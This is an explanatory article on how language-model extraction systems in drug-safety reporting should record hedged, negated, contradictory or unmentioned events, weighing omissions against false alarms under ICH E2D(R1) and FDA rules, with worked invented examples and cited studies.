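# How an Extraction Model Should Handle Ambiguous Text When Omissions Are Costly

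## What an extraction model does and why omissions are hard to see

Information extraction turns free text into structured records, made up of named fields with values that a database can store, search and count. Older systems used keyword lists and hand-written rules. Newer ones increasingly use a large language model, which is software that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text and can follow written instructions.

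An obvious use for such software is pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines during and after their development. Much of the evidence is prose, such as clinic notes, discharge summaries, journal articles and messages from patients. Staff have to turn this into individual case safety reports, structured records that companies and regulators exchange, each covering one patient's suspected adverse reaction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million of these reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026).

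### From message to record

Suppose a drug company's inbox receives this invented message:

> Mum started Drug A in March. She's not been right since and may have had a fit last week, though the GP thought she fainted. No chest pain. The rash she had before has gone.

An extraction model has to find the stretches of text that might matter and label each one as a medicine, an event or a date. It also has to determine each item's assertion status, meaning whether the text describes it as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, past or belonging to someone else. Then it has to link each event to the right medicine and person. A language model may do all of this in one pass, but a careful record still has to include the result of every step.

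| Words in the message | What a careful record holds |
|---|---|
| "Mum" | The patient is the sender's mother |
| "started Drug A in March" | Medicine: Drug A, from March, year unknown |
| "not been right since" | Event: unspecified decline, present |
| "may have had a fit last week" | Event: seizure, possible, last week |
| "the GP thought she fainted" | A doctor's rival reading of the same episode |
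| "No chest pain" | Event: chest pain, absent |
| "The rash she had before has gone" | Event: rash, past; may or may not predate Drug A |

An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence after a medicine is used, whether or not the medicine caused it. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, separate this from the narrower adverse drug reaction, where someone at least reasonably suspects that the medicine was the cause. So last week's episode counts as an adverse event whether it was a fit or a faint. The doubt is about which of the two it was, and a model that settles the doubt by recording nothing has thrown away something that both the sender and the GP think happened. (Regulators have their own rules on which doubtful cases a company must report.)

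An omission is a relevant item in the source that doesn't appear anywhere in the output. If the record lists only Drug A and a start date, the possible fit is an omission. A false alarm is an item that the record lists as relevant when it isn't, such as chest pain when the model drops the "no" from "no chest pain".

There are two better ways to handle the doubtful episode. The model can flag it by recording "possible seizure, GP suspected a faint" and sending that to a person, or it can abstain by stating that it gives no value for the type of event. Like an omission, an abstention supplies no answer, but somebody can follow it up. An empty field could mean either that the sender mentioned nothing or that the model missed it.

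Partial omissions are awkward to score. Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, counted a false negative when a note documented an item and the model extracted nothing, and a false positive when the model extracted something undocumented or incorrect. By that rule, a record of "fainted, confirmed" would probably count as a false positive, even though it also omits the possible fit.

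Recall is the share of relevant items that the model captures, and precision is the share of captured items that are relevant. Researchers measure both by comparing the model's output with a reference standard, which is a set of labels made by people. Suppose the labellers count two adverse events in this message, the general decline and last week's episode, and exclude the rash because it may predate Drug A. A model that captures the episode, misses the decline and adds chest pain has found one of the two events, so its recall is 50%. One of its two captures is correct, so its precision is also 50%.

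Many models can also attach a probability to each item. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. About one in ten of the items that a well-calibrated model puts at 10% are real. A single message can't show whether a model is well calibrated. If the model puts the possible seizure at 10% and it was real, the model may still be perfectly calibrated, but a system that drops everything under 50% will have omitted it.

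### Accuracy when events are rare

Now let the inbox receive 10,000 messages a month, 200 of which describe a real adverse event. (These numbers are invented too.) The prevalence, the share of messages that are truly relevant, is then 2%. A model that finds nothing at all is right about the other 9,800, so its accuracy is 98% and its recall is zero. Compare it with a model that captures 180 of the 200 events and raises 400 false alarms along the way:

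| | Finds nothing | Finds 180, with 400 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a person sees | 0 | 580 |
| Omissions | 200 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95.8% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined | 31% |

Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the useless model. Whether finding 180 events justifies 400 false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and accuracy weights both kinds equally.

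The second model's two kinds of mistakes also end up in different places. All 400 false alarms go into the review queue of flagged items, where a person can reject them. The 20 omissions are in the discard pile, the 9,420 messages that the system classified as irrelevant and that nobody reviews by default. Only one in 471 of those messages is an omission, so a random sample of 100 would contain none about four times in five. Estimating the number of missed items therefore takes a more deliberate method.

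### Nothing to click on

In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) build a general argument about clinical AI around this asymmetry. When a model's output contains a claim that the patient's data do not support (often called a hallucination), the standard remedy is to link the claim to its source. A reviewer who sees "chest pain" in the record can follow the link, find "No chest pain" and delete the entry. If the model leaves out a fit, the record has no entry for it and so no link for the reviewer to follow.

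They concede that linking is imperfect, since people often don't check, but they see no equivalent for omissions. The only complete remedy is to reread the whole source. That is quick for four sentences, but the company bought the model to avoid reading 9,420 messages. Information in long patient records can also be lost before extraction, because a search step usually selects which notes the model gets and may miss relevant ones.

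Clinicians don't seem to be watching for omissions. In a study still under way, all eight clinicians the lead author has interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had given serious thought to omissions until asked. Roberts and colleagues also say they know of no large study of the harm omissions do, partly because recall is so hard to measure.

A second model can check the first, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that it detects omissions less reliably than added or altered content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes, where the two notes in a pair differed by a single planted error. It measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They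 attribute this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the judge nothing to check. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate planted-error study in which reviewing physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. If that holds more widely, the main difficulty for human review is showing a person the source text and the record together, which never happens for discarded text.

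### How often language models leave things out

The largest manual count comes from clinical note-writing. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments. In each, a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 consultation transcripts, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

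Those two percentages have different denominators, so their ratio means little. Counts per note are easier to compare, and the notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which follows if you compare individual errors. But there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a patient in this study was more exposed to major omissions.

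The rates also changed a great deal with the instructions. In a series of experiments that asked for structured output, the form closest to extraction, revised prompts reduced major omissions from 61 to none over 25 notes. But asking the model to list the facts before writing the note raised major omissions to 47, from 24 with an earlier structured prompt. All of the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product prompts served as the baseline.

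Work from 2026 also mostly reports more omissions than errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In the paper's own test, two clinicians reviewed ten candidate omissions for each of 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) concerns care decisions rather than extraction, but omission rates also exceeded error rates in 29 of the 30 models tested.

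Any single omission rate deserves less weight than its decimal places suggest. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial products that draft clinical notes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Omissions made up 23.1% of their findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits. They also re-reviewed a sample of the candidate errors, changing only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Differences between published omission rates may therefore reflect the reviewers as much as the models.

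Reference notes written by humans also omit facts. In their work on judges, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the larger collection, missing facts were the most common kind. If a reference note leaves out the fit, a model that also leaves it out is scored as correct.

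The extraction studies matter more here, though, because a summary is supposed to leave things out and an extraction model mostly isn't. Their results are less one-sided. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026), GPT-5.2 assigned disease categories to 100 neurology notes with 22 omissions and 83 apparent false alarms, 45 of which looked valid on a second reading. The results in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) are more worrying. The better of its two models, MedGemma 3, had a recall of 59.3%, and neither model returned any value for three variables that the charts contained. The text was hardest to interpret for these three, since two call for clinical judgement and the evidence for the third may be scattered across several notes.

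*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o system that looked for immune reactions to cancer treatment. Its recall ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across three groups of patients, and it correctly cleared 85% to 94% of the cases without a reaction. Even at the best end of both ranges, it would produce 24 omissions and 588 false alarms in the 10,000 messages. The paper also reports that GPT-4 scored about 92% on recognising medicines but only 52% to 69% on adverse events. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so they don't show whether omissions or false alarms are more common. For example, F1 is 0.6 whether precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.45 or the other way round.

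### Where drug safety uses these models now

At a meeting with industry in February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) listed seven emerging uses of AI among European regulators, including screening the literature for case reports, triaging serious reports and extracting reaction data. The agency's work plan includes guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance. In the United States, the FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025) covers tools for spotting duplicate reports and for finding anaphylaxis in health records. The research is broad but mostly untested in live use. Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies, the largest group of them on clinical notes, and found that most were retrospective, benchmark or proof-of-concept work. They conclude that the evidence supports supervised use for specific tasks but not autonomous decisions.

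*Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, by Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, describes a pilot at the drug maker GSK in which a commercial model screened 89 abstracts and correctly identified all 25 that contained an adverse event. They see an opportunity to gradually stop having people review all of the literature. Twenty-five abstracts are too few to support that change. A model that misses one event in nine would still have about a one in twenty chance of identifying all 25, and if there were 200 real events a month, it would miss about 22 of them.

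## Establishing what must be captured

A missing item is an omission only if the model should have captured it, so building or scoring a model requires first defining what it must capture. In drug safety, regulators have already defined most of this. They accept incomplete and doubtful reports more readily than a newcomer might expect.

### Which rules apply

The main text is E2D(R1), a guideline on reports about medicines already on sale. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European edition, the EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect on 18 March 2026, and companies had until 18 September to adapt. The US edition, the FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), replaced guidance from 2003.

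E2D(R1) leaves many details to regional rules. In the EU, these rules are in Module VI of the Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, the EMA's guidance for companies and regulators. The EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) instructs companies to keep following the current Module VI on those points. The *PRAC workplan 2026*, from the EMA's safety committee, includes a revision of the module, and the EMA has told industry that it will release the new version for public comment.

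In the United States, the binding text is *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). FDA guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the rule. The most concrete examples are in the FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997). The agency proposed to replace that document in a 2001 draft, but E2D(R1) still uses the four criteria that the 1997 document explains.

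### Four things a report needs

A case qualifies as an individual case safety report once the company has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event. None of the four requires certainty or much detail.

A patient is identifiable if the information shows that a specific person exists, even without a name. Under E2D(R1), one detail is enough, such as an age group, sex or initials. The FDA would accept "an elderly woman had anaphylaxis" but not "some patients got anaphylaxis", which doesn't refer to a specific person. A number alone isn't enough either, so a message about twenty patients with no identifying details also needs follow-up before anyone creates a report.

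For the reporter, a name, an email address or a description such as "pharmacist" is enough, but a social media username alone is not. Someone who wants to stay anonymous still counts, as long as the company knows that the person exists. If the sender has no first-hand knowledge of the event, the EMA considers the report incomplete and wants the company to try to verify that the patient and a reporter exist.

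The suspect medicine is usually easy to identify. If a journal article names only the active substance, a company that can't rule out its own product must presume the medicine was its own.

The FDA says the event needs at least a sign, a symptom or a diagnosis, and rejects "experienced unspecified injury" as too vague. In 1997 the FDA expected companies to report a patient's death even when nobody knew what event had led to it, while E2D(R1) leaves cases with only an outcome to regional rules. An extraction model should capture a bare "he died" whatever the region and let the company apply the local rule.

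Companies must also record some things that aren't symptoms. E2D(R1) lists overdose, misuse, medication errors, off-label use, exposure during pregnancy or breastfeeding, and lack of effect. Companies should record these even if no harm followed, although regional rules determine whether they submit them. The US definition of an adverse drug experience, in the eCFR, goes further by including any failure of the drug's expected action. A model that extracts only symptoms would miss statements such as "the tablets do nothing for her".

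### Why a message implies suspicion

A spontaneous report is one that a patient, relative or health professional sends on their own initiative, outside any organised data collection. For reporting purposes, E2D(R1) treats every such report as implying that the sender suspects the medicine, even if the sender doesn't mention a cause. The guideline doesn't give a reason, but people rarely write to a drug company about something they think is unrelated to its drug. Most patients also couldn't defend a causal claim, so requiring one would exclude many of their reports.

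Solicited reports are handled differently. When a company collects health information through a study or patient support programme, it will receive reports of events that nobody connects with the medicine. These reports need a causality assessment, and the company submits them only if the reporter or the company sees at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine was responsible. Under E2D(R1), companies should not file individual reports on events found when researchers reuse existing medical records, unless regional rules require it. The same sentence may therefore need different treatment depending on how it arrived, so the record has to include the channel.

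The US rule counts an event "whether or not considered drug related". It also allows a company to report an event without admitting that the drug caused harm, which removes one reason to leave out doubtful events.

### When the clock starts

Events that are both serious and unexpected are the most urgent, and companies have 15 calendar days to report them. An event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay, leaves lasting disability or involves a birth defect. Other important medical events can qualify on medical judgement. An event is unexpected if the product information doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. If a company can't tell whether an event is expected, the EMA wants the company to treat it as unexpected.

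Under E2D(R1), day zero is the date when anyone working for the company, including contractors, first has enough information to see that the case meets the four criteria. If someone posts that information on the company's own website, day zero is the date of the post. The US rule counts from the company's initial receipt.

Neither text mentions a message that only software has read. Suppose the invented message about Mum arrives on 1 June, the model discards it and an audit finds it on 1 August. Under the US wording, a 15-day deadline would have passed on 16 June. Under E2D(R1), the company could argue that none of its personnel had the information until August. That argument seems weak, because the company chose not to have anyone read its inbox.

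A company gets a new deadline for the follow-up report when a reporter sends new medical information, but not when it corrects a mistake after an internal quality check. If the model recorded "fainted" and a reviewer later finds "may have had a fit" in the original message, the reporter hasn't told the company anything new, so the company is probably late.

### The duty to ask

When one of the four criteria is missing, the company must try to find it. The EMA expects companies to ask specific questions, record every attempt, and put serious and unexpected cases first. US companies must promptly investigate every case covered by a 15-day report and should keep a record of unsuccessful steps.

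Some cases still lack one of the four elements after an active search. In its 1997 guidance, the FDA asked companies not to submit these cases and warned that it would return them marked "insufficient data for a report". Companies still have to document the search. The US rule also requires them to keep records for 10 years of all adverse drug experiences they know about, including raw data and correspondence.

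The four criteria determine what a company submits, but it would be a mistake to build them into the model as a filter, because nobody can follow up a passage that the model has dropped. The model also has to capture incomplete cases so that someone can complete them.

### What this means for the invented message

The message about Mum probably meets all four criteria on arrival. "Mum" gives the patient's sex, the sender is a relative with a return address, Drug A is the suspect medicine, and a fit and a faint are both recognisable events. The company doesn't know Mum's age, her dose or the diagnosis, but it doesn't need them to start. If the sender didn't see the episode, that part of the report is second-hand and the company should try to verify it.

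| Words in the message | Treatment under the rules | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "may have had a fit last week, though the GP thought she fainted" | Reportable now, with both readings | Who saw it? Did the GP run any tests? |
| "not been right since" | Include in the report; probably too vague to support one alone | What changed, and when? |
| "started Drug A in March" | Suspect medicine | What dose? Is she still taking it? |
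| "The rash she had before has gone" | Keep; not reportable until the timing is clear | Did it begin before the first dose? |
| "No chest pain" | Keep as a negative finding | Nothing |

The choice between a fit and a faint affects the reporting deadline. E2D(R1) and the US rule both give convulsions as an example of an event that may be serious without a hospital stay, and neither gives fainting. If Drug A's product information mentions neither event, "possible fit" may well mean a 15-day report where "fainted" would not. E2D(R1) has a default for when it is unclear whether an event is expected, but none for when it is unclear whether an event is serious. It leaves that to medical judgement, and whoever makes the judgement needs to see both readings.

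The EMA also requires the report to include the reporter's own words and wants companies to avoid inferences. A company may add its own assessment if it labels it clearly. So the report should include "may have had a fit" as written, with the GP's opinion next to it. A model that records either a confirmed seizure or a confirmed faint breaks this rule.

Small changes to the message would leave the company without a valid report. "Mum started Drug A in March and she's not been right since" has a patient but no definite symptom. "Several people at Mum's care home have had fits on Drug A" has a serious event but no identifiable patient. The second message is clearly more worrying than the first, but the company should keep both and reply to both senders.

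### The case against capturing everything

In 1997 the FDA complained that it was receiving more reports with too little data to begin an evaluation. The largest growth was in reports of non-serious events that the product information already listed. The EMA warns that duplicate reports harm signal detection, the search for patterns that suggest a new or changed risk. Duplicates often arise when a patient and a doctor both report the same event, as could easily happen with Mum and her GP. If one wrote "fit" and the other "faint", the match would be harder to find.

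The proportional reporting ratio, a common screening method, shows how this can hide a risk. It divides the share of a drug's reports that mention an event by the same share for all other drugs. A ratio of 2 is a common threshold for a closer look. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that Drug A has 1,000 reports, 10 of which mention a seizure, and that 0.5% of reports for other drugs mention one.

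| What happens | Seizure reports out of all Drug A reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 10 of 1,000 | 2.0 |
| The model omits 5 of the seizure reports | 5 of 995 | 1.0 |
| The company adds 1,000 trivial reports | 10 of 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Five of the seizure reports arrive twice | 15 of 1,005 | 3.0 |

Omissions and noise distort the ratio equally here, so the critics have a point. But noise is easier to correct. An analyst can filter out the trivial reports, or notice that there are ten seizures, but can't recover the five missing reports from the database. Noise also does less harm when every company adds it at a similar rate, because it then lowers both shares.

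The FDA's own remedy in 1997 was to let companies submit fewer reports while still recording the same events. It invited them to apply for permission to hold back individual reports of non-serious, listed events. They had to keep those reports on file, count them in their periodic summaries and supply any of them within five days of a request. The agency didn't intend to offer this for vaccines, blood products or new biological medicines in their first year. It wanted to keep reviewing every report on these products, partly because minor complaints might reveal a problem with one production lot.

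The FDA gave no figures for how many signals the extra reports had hidden, so the harm from the noise is hard to estimate. The complaint is mostly about what companies send to regulators. Reviewers can reject an extraction model's false alarms before that point, though the time this takes isn't trivial. If 400 false alarms a month lead reviewers to stop reading carefully, they could find fewer real cases even though the model captures more.

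### Leaving the cause to someone else

Extraction establishes what happened, according to the text. Causality assessment is the separate judgement of whether the medicine was responsible, and it relies on facts that extraction has to supply. The US rule lists facts including whether the event eased after the patient stopped or reduced the drug, whether it returned when they restarted, what else they were taking and what conditions they already had. The message about Mum gives a starting month and a rough date for the episode. It doesn't mention epilepsy, other medicines or whether she is still taking Drug A, so any cause a model assigned from it would be a guess.

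A model that dropped events because it guessed the drug hadn't caused them would also tend to remove new reactions and keep familiar ones. Its knowledge of side effects comes largely from what people have already published, so a seizure in someone taking a drug with no known link to seizures will tend to look like a coincidence. But regulators want to hear within 15 days about serious events that aren't in the product information.

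If the sender had added "the GP says it's nothing to do with Drug A", the model should still record the event, along with who rejected the link, because people can only apply the reporting rules to events in the record. Those rules vary by source. E2D(R1) tells companies not to file a report when a journal article's author explicitly states that the event had nothing to do with the medicine. For a solicited report, the reporter's suspicion is enough even if the company disagrees.

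This approach is harder to apply to hospital notes. The notes of someone with advanced cancer may mention dozens of symptoms, most of them due to the disease, and a reviewer who received every one as a possible reaction would soon be overwhelmed. Hints about cause can help if the system uses them to rank events for the reviewer rather than to delete them. Timing is a little different, because the text often states it directly, and an event that ended before the first dose can't be an adverse event of that drug. The model should still record the event with its date, because the date may be wrong and an earlier illness may help explain a later one.

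## Recording each kind of ambiguity

The EMA wants a report to keep the sender's own words, but thousands of phrases like "may have had a fit" are hard to search or count. The model therefore has to quote the uncertain wording and also label the doubt, and the label should show a reviewer what would resolve it.

### Doubt in the text and doubt in the model

Whoever wrote the invented message doesn't know whether Mum had a fit or a faint. The message doesn't contain the answer, so no model can find it by reading more carefully. Suppose the sender had written "she was fit and well until March". A weak model might give some probability to a seizure, but an English speaker would know that "fit" meant healthy. This uncertainty comes from the model's limitations, and a better model would remove it.

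Showing the passage to a few competent readers is a practical way to tell whether the uncertainty comes from the model or the text. If the readers agree on what the sender meant, it comes from the model, and a reviewer can resolve it in seconds by reading the sentence. If they agree that the sender left the question open, or can't agree with each other, it comes from the text. A reviewer then has to ask the sender or consult a second document, and sometimes the uncertainty remains.

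A single number can't represent both the sender's uncertainty and the model's. A score of 50% for "seizure" could mean that the model clearly recognised the sender's uncertainty, or that it couldn't interpret the sentence. The record needs one field for assertion status, which describes the text, and another for confidence, which describes the model. Commercial labels can blur this distinction. Amazon's service for clinical text has a label named "low confidence", and *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) matches it to "possible". The label apparently refers to the clinician's confidence, but the name could just as well refer to the software's.

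### Nine kinds of ambiguity

Some of the examples below come from the message about Mum, and the others are things its sender might have added.

| Kind | Example | What the model should record |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "may have had a fit" | Possible, with the hedging words and which way they lean |
| Negated | "No chest pain" | Absent, with the words that deny it |
| Vague | "not been right since" | Present, in the sender's words, with no diagnosis added |
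| Historical | "she had fits as a girl" | Past, with any date |
| Hypothetical | "I read that it can cause fits" | Hypothetical, not an event |
| About another person | "my aunt had a fit on it too" | The event, attached to the aunt |
| Contradictory | "a fit", but "the GP thought she fainted" | Both versions, and who holds each |
| Unclear in time | "the rash she had before" | The event, with the earliest and latest dates that the words allow |
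| Silent | No mention of epilepsy | "Not stated", if epilepsy is on the checklist |

A plain negation isn't ambiguous to a human reader. It belongs in the table because software often misreads it or throws it away.

One passage can belong in several rows. Last week's episode is hedged and contradictory, and the rash is past and unclear in time. "If she has another fit I'll stop the tablets" describes a hypothetical fit, but "another" implies that she has already had one, so the model should record two items.

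Hedges also lean positive or negative. Items described as "probably a fit" and "probably not a fit" might both be fits, but a reviewer who has time for only one should check the first. Systems often lose this difference. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* had only 173 scan reports, so it merged "probable negative" and "probable positive" into a single "probable" class, which it acknowledges made the output less useful to clinicians. Microsoft's clinical text service does distinguish positive, negative and neutral versions of "possible".

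Drug safety needs a different rule from hospital software for statements about people other than the patient. A hospital system can reasonably leave a relative's illness out of the patient's problem list because it is background. In a drug safety report, an aunt who had a fit on Drug A is a second patient with a second suspected reaction. If the sender had written "my aunt has epilepsy", that would be family history, which would bear on what caused Mum's episode. The model should keep both kinds of statement and attach each to the right person.

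An apparent contradiction may be a change over time. In *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.8% of 290 emergency department notes had conflicting values for the same item, which they attributed to changes in the patient's condition rather than labelling mistakes. Conflicts between notes are harder to handle. The clinical data teams in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) had not yet settled how a model should prioritise conflicting or uncertain information. Where missing an event has serious consequences, the safest approach is to store each version with its date and author instead of choosing one.

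Any message leaves out almost every possible fact, so the model should write "not stated" only for a fixed checklist of facts that the safety team would otherwise have to ask about. For a possible seizure, these might be whether the patient has epilepsy, takes other medicines or is still taking the drug.

### Where the categories came from

Most of these categories predate language models. In 2001 Wendy Chapman and colleagues published NegEx, a set of rules for finding negated conditions in hospital records. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes the three lists of phrases that NegEx uses. The first holds phrases that negate a condition after them, such as "no signs of", and the second holds phrases that negate a condition before them. The third holds phrases that only look like negations, so that the rules can ignore them.

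NegEx includes "unlikely" among the phrases that negate a condition mentioned before them. It would treat "seizure unlikely" as a denial, although a doctor who writes that hasn't ruled out a seizure. This does little harm in a search for patients who definitely have a disease, but in drug safety it means a doubtful event is recorded as absent.

ConText, which Chapman and colleagues introduced in 2007, extended the method to record when a condition occurred and who had it. According to *ContextD*, which adapts the algorithm to Dutch, each condition starts with three default values: not negated, recent, and belonging to the patient. A value changes only if a trigger phrase in the same sentence covers the condition. These values can't represent "may have", so ConText would record Mum's episode as a definite, recent fit. It might well assign "Mum had a fit" to the wrong person, because "Mum"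 in a hospital note is nearly always a relative of the patient. Developers later extended ConText to record certainty when reading lung scan reports, according to *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports*.

BioScope, a labelled collection of medical and biological texts that Veronika Vincze and colleagues published in 2008, marks the words that signal negation or speculation and the part of the sentence each one affects. These labels make it possible to check whether a "may" applies to the fit or to something else in the sentence.

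The i2b2 challenges, a series of public competitions on hospital records, turned the categories into standard tests. The 2008 challenge asked whether patients had obesity and related diseases, and *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* lists its four answers as present, absent, questionable and unmentioned. The 2010 challenge sorted medical problems into six classes, which *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and not associated with the patient.

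The 2010 list has no "unmentioned" label because every problem in the data is already marked in the text. For the same reason, a high score on that test doesn't show that a system would have found the problems itself.

### How well models recognise assertion status

Kocaman and colleagues, who all work for John Snow Labs, ran several systems on the 2010 test set. The company sells clinical language software and built the better of the two models below, a small language model trained on the challenge's own examples. The scores are F1, and neither model has a separate score for "conditional".

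| Status | Items in the test set | GPT-4o | Trained 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |
| Someone else | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |

"Possible" is the weakest class for the trained model and nearly the weakest for GPT-4o. No system scored above 0.787 on it. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the trained model did much better on two classes with fewer examples. I suspect "possible" is also hard because it has no sharp boundary with "present" or "absent", so human labellers probably disagree about it more often too.

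The GPT-4o result is probably a low estimate. The data licence forbids sending the data to outside services, so the researchers disguised the medical terms first. They also told the model to choose "the most confident one" if several statuses applied, which is the wrong instruction for a passage that is both hedged and contradictory. GPT-4o is an old model, too. NegEx scored 0.897 on absent conditions, slightly above GPT-4o, but that figure covers only the 76% of negated items it matched.

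Newer models handle plain negation well. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested negation detection for alert words such as "fracture" and "infarct" in 1,200 radiology reports. GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974 given ten examples, and small models trained on 4,200 labelled reports reached 0.982 to 0.985.

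Their labels have only two classes, however. "Infarct cannot be excluded" counts as positive, which suits a system that must not miss much. But a finding that the radiologist couldn't assess because the patient moved counts as negated, just like one the radiologist looked for and didn't find. That is defensible for deciding which words to highlight on a screen, but a safety database would lose the fact that the question is still open. The test set had only nine alert words in this kind of speculation, and recall on them ranged from 52% to 100% across models, so the study shows little about how well models handle it.

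Negation is also harder in some languages and for some models. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, two models without task-specific training were unreliable on negation in German emergency notes, and a smaller model trained for the task did consistently better. The paper's pipeline excludes negated symptoms from further analysis, so any symptom it wrongly marks as negated is omitted. Keeping the symptom with the status "absent" would prevent this omission.

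### A record with room for doubt

A record that preserves doubt needs seven fields. Here they are for last week's episode, with a careful record beside a bad one. (The confidence figures are invented.)

| Field | Careful record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | "may have had a fit last week, though the GP thought she fainted" | "the GP thought she fainted" |
| Candidate item | Seizure | Fainting |
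| Assertion status | Possible | Present |
| Reason for doubt | Sender hedges; GP disagrees | Blank |
| Competing readings | Fainting, according to the GP | Blank |
| Confidence | 96% | 91% |
| Action | Flag, and ask the sender what happened | Accept |

The bad record would pass a casual check against the source, because it quotes real words from the message and follows the GP's opinion. But the quotation starts too late and leaves out the possible seizure. The model has also recorded as fact what the GP only "thought". The sender doesn't mention whether the GP saw the episode, so that opinion may rest on the family's description.

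Confidence here means the model's estimate that a reviewer would accept the entry as written. The careful record's 96% applies to the whole entry, "seizure, possible, GP disagrees". It isn't a 96% chance that Mum had a seizure. If the system estimates that chance as well, it should store it under another name. (How to obtain trustworthy numbers is a separate problem.)

Both readings belong in one entry because there was one episode. Two entries would suggest that Mum had a fit and also fainted. A search for either word should still return the entry.

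The rest of the message needs less work:

| Passage | Candidate item | Status | Doubt and competing readings | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mum" | Patient is the sender's mother | Present | None | 99% | Accept |
| "started Drug A in March" | Drug A, from March | Present | Year not stated | 97% | Accept |
| "She's not been right since" | Unspecified decline | Present | Vague; may or may not include last week's episode | 90% | Flag |
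| "No chest pain" | Chest pain | Absent | None | 99% | Keep |
| "The rash she had before has gone" | Rash | Past | Before March, or only before last week | 93% | Flag |

Competing readings need their own field. For example, "past" is the correct status for the rash whether or not the rash began before the first dose, so the status alone doesn't show that the timing is uncertain.

Reviewing seven fields for every item would be tedious, so the reviewer's screen can hide the two doubt fields when they are empty, as they are for most items.

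### Ruled out, not stated and cannot tell

Suppose the safety team wants to know whether Mum has epilepsy. If the message says "She's never had epilepsy", the answer is "no", at least according to the sender. If the message doesn't mention epilepsy, the answer is "not stated" and the team should ask. If it says "There was talk of epilepsy years ago", the answer is "cannot tell" and the team should ask a more specific question, perhaps of the GP. If the form records all three as "no", the team won't know that the second and third cases need follow-up.

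Language models have trouble with these boundaries. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested a small version of GPT-5.4 on 6,500 hospital discharge summaries, using three wordings of the same task. Each of the 17 fields could be "yes", "no" or "not documented". Of the 24,523 disagreements between wordings, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

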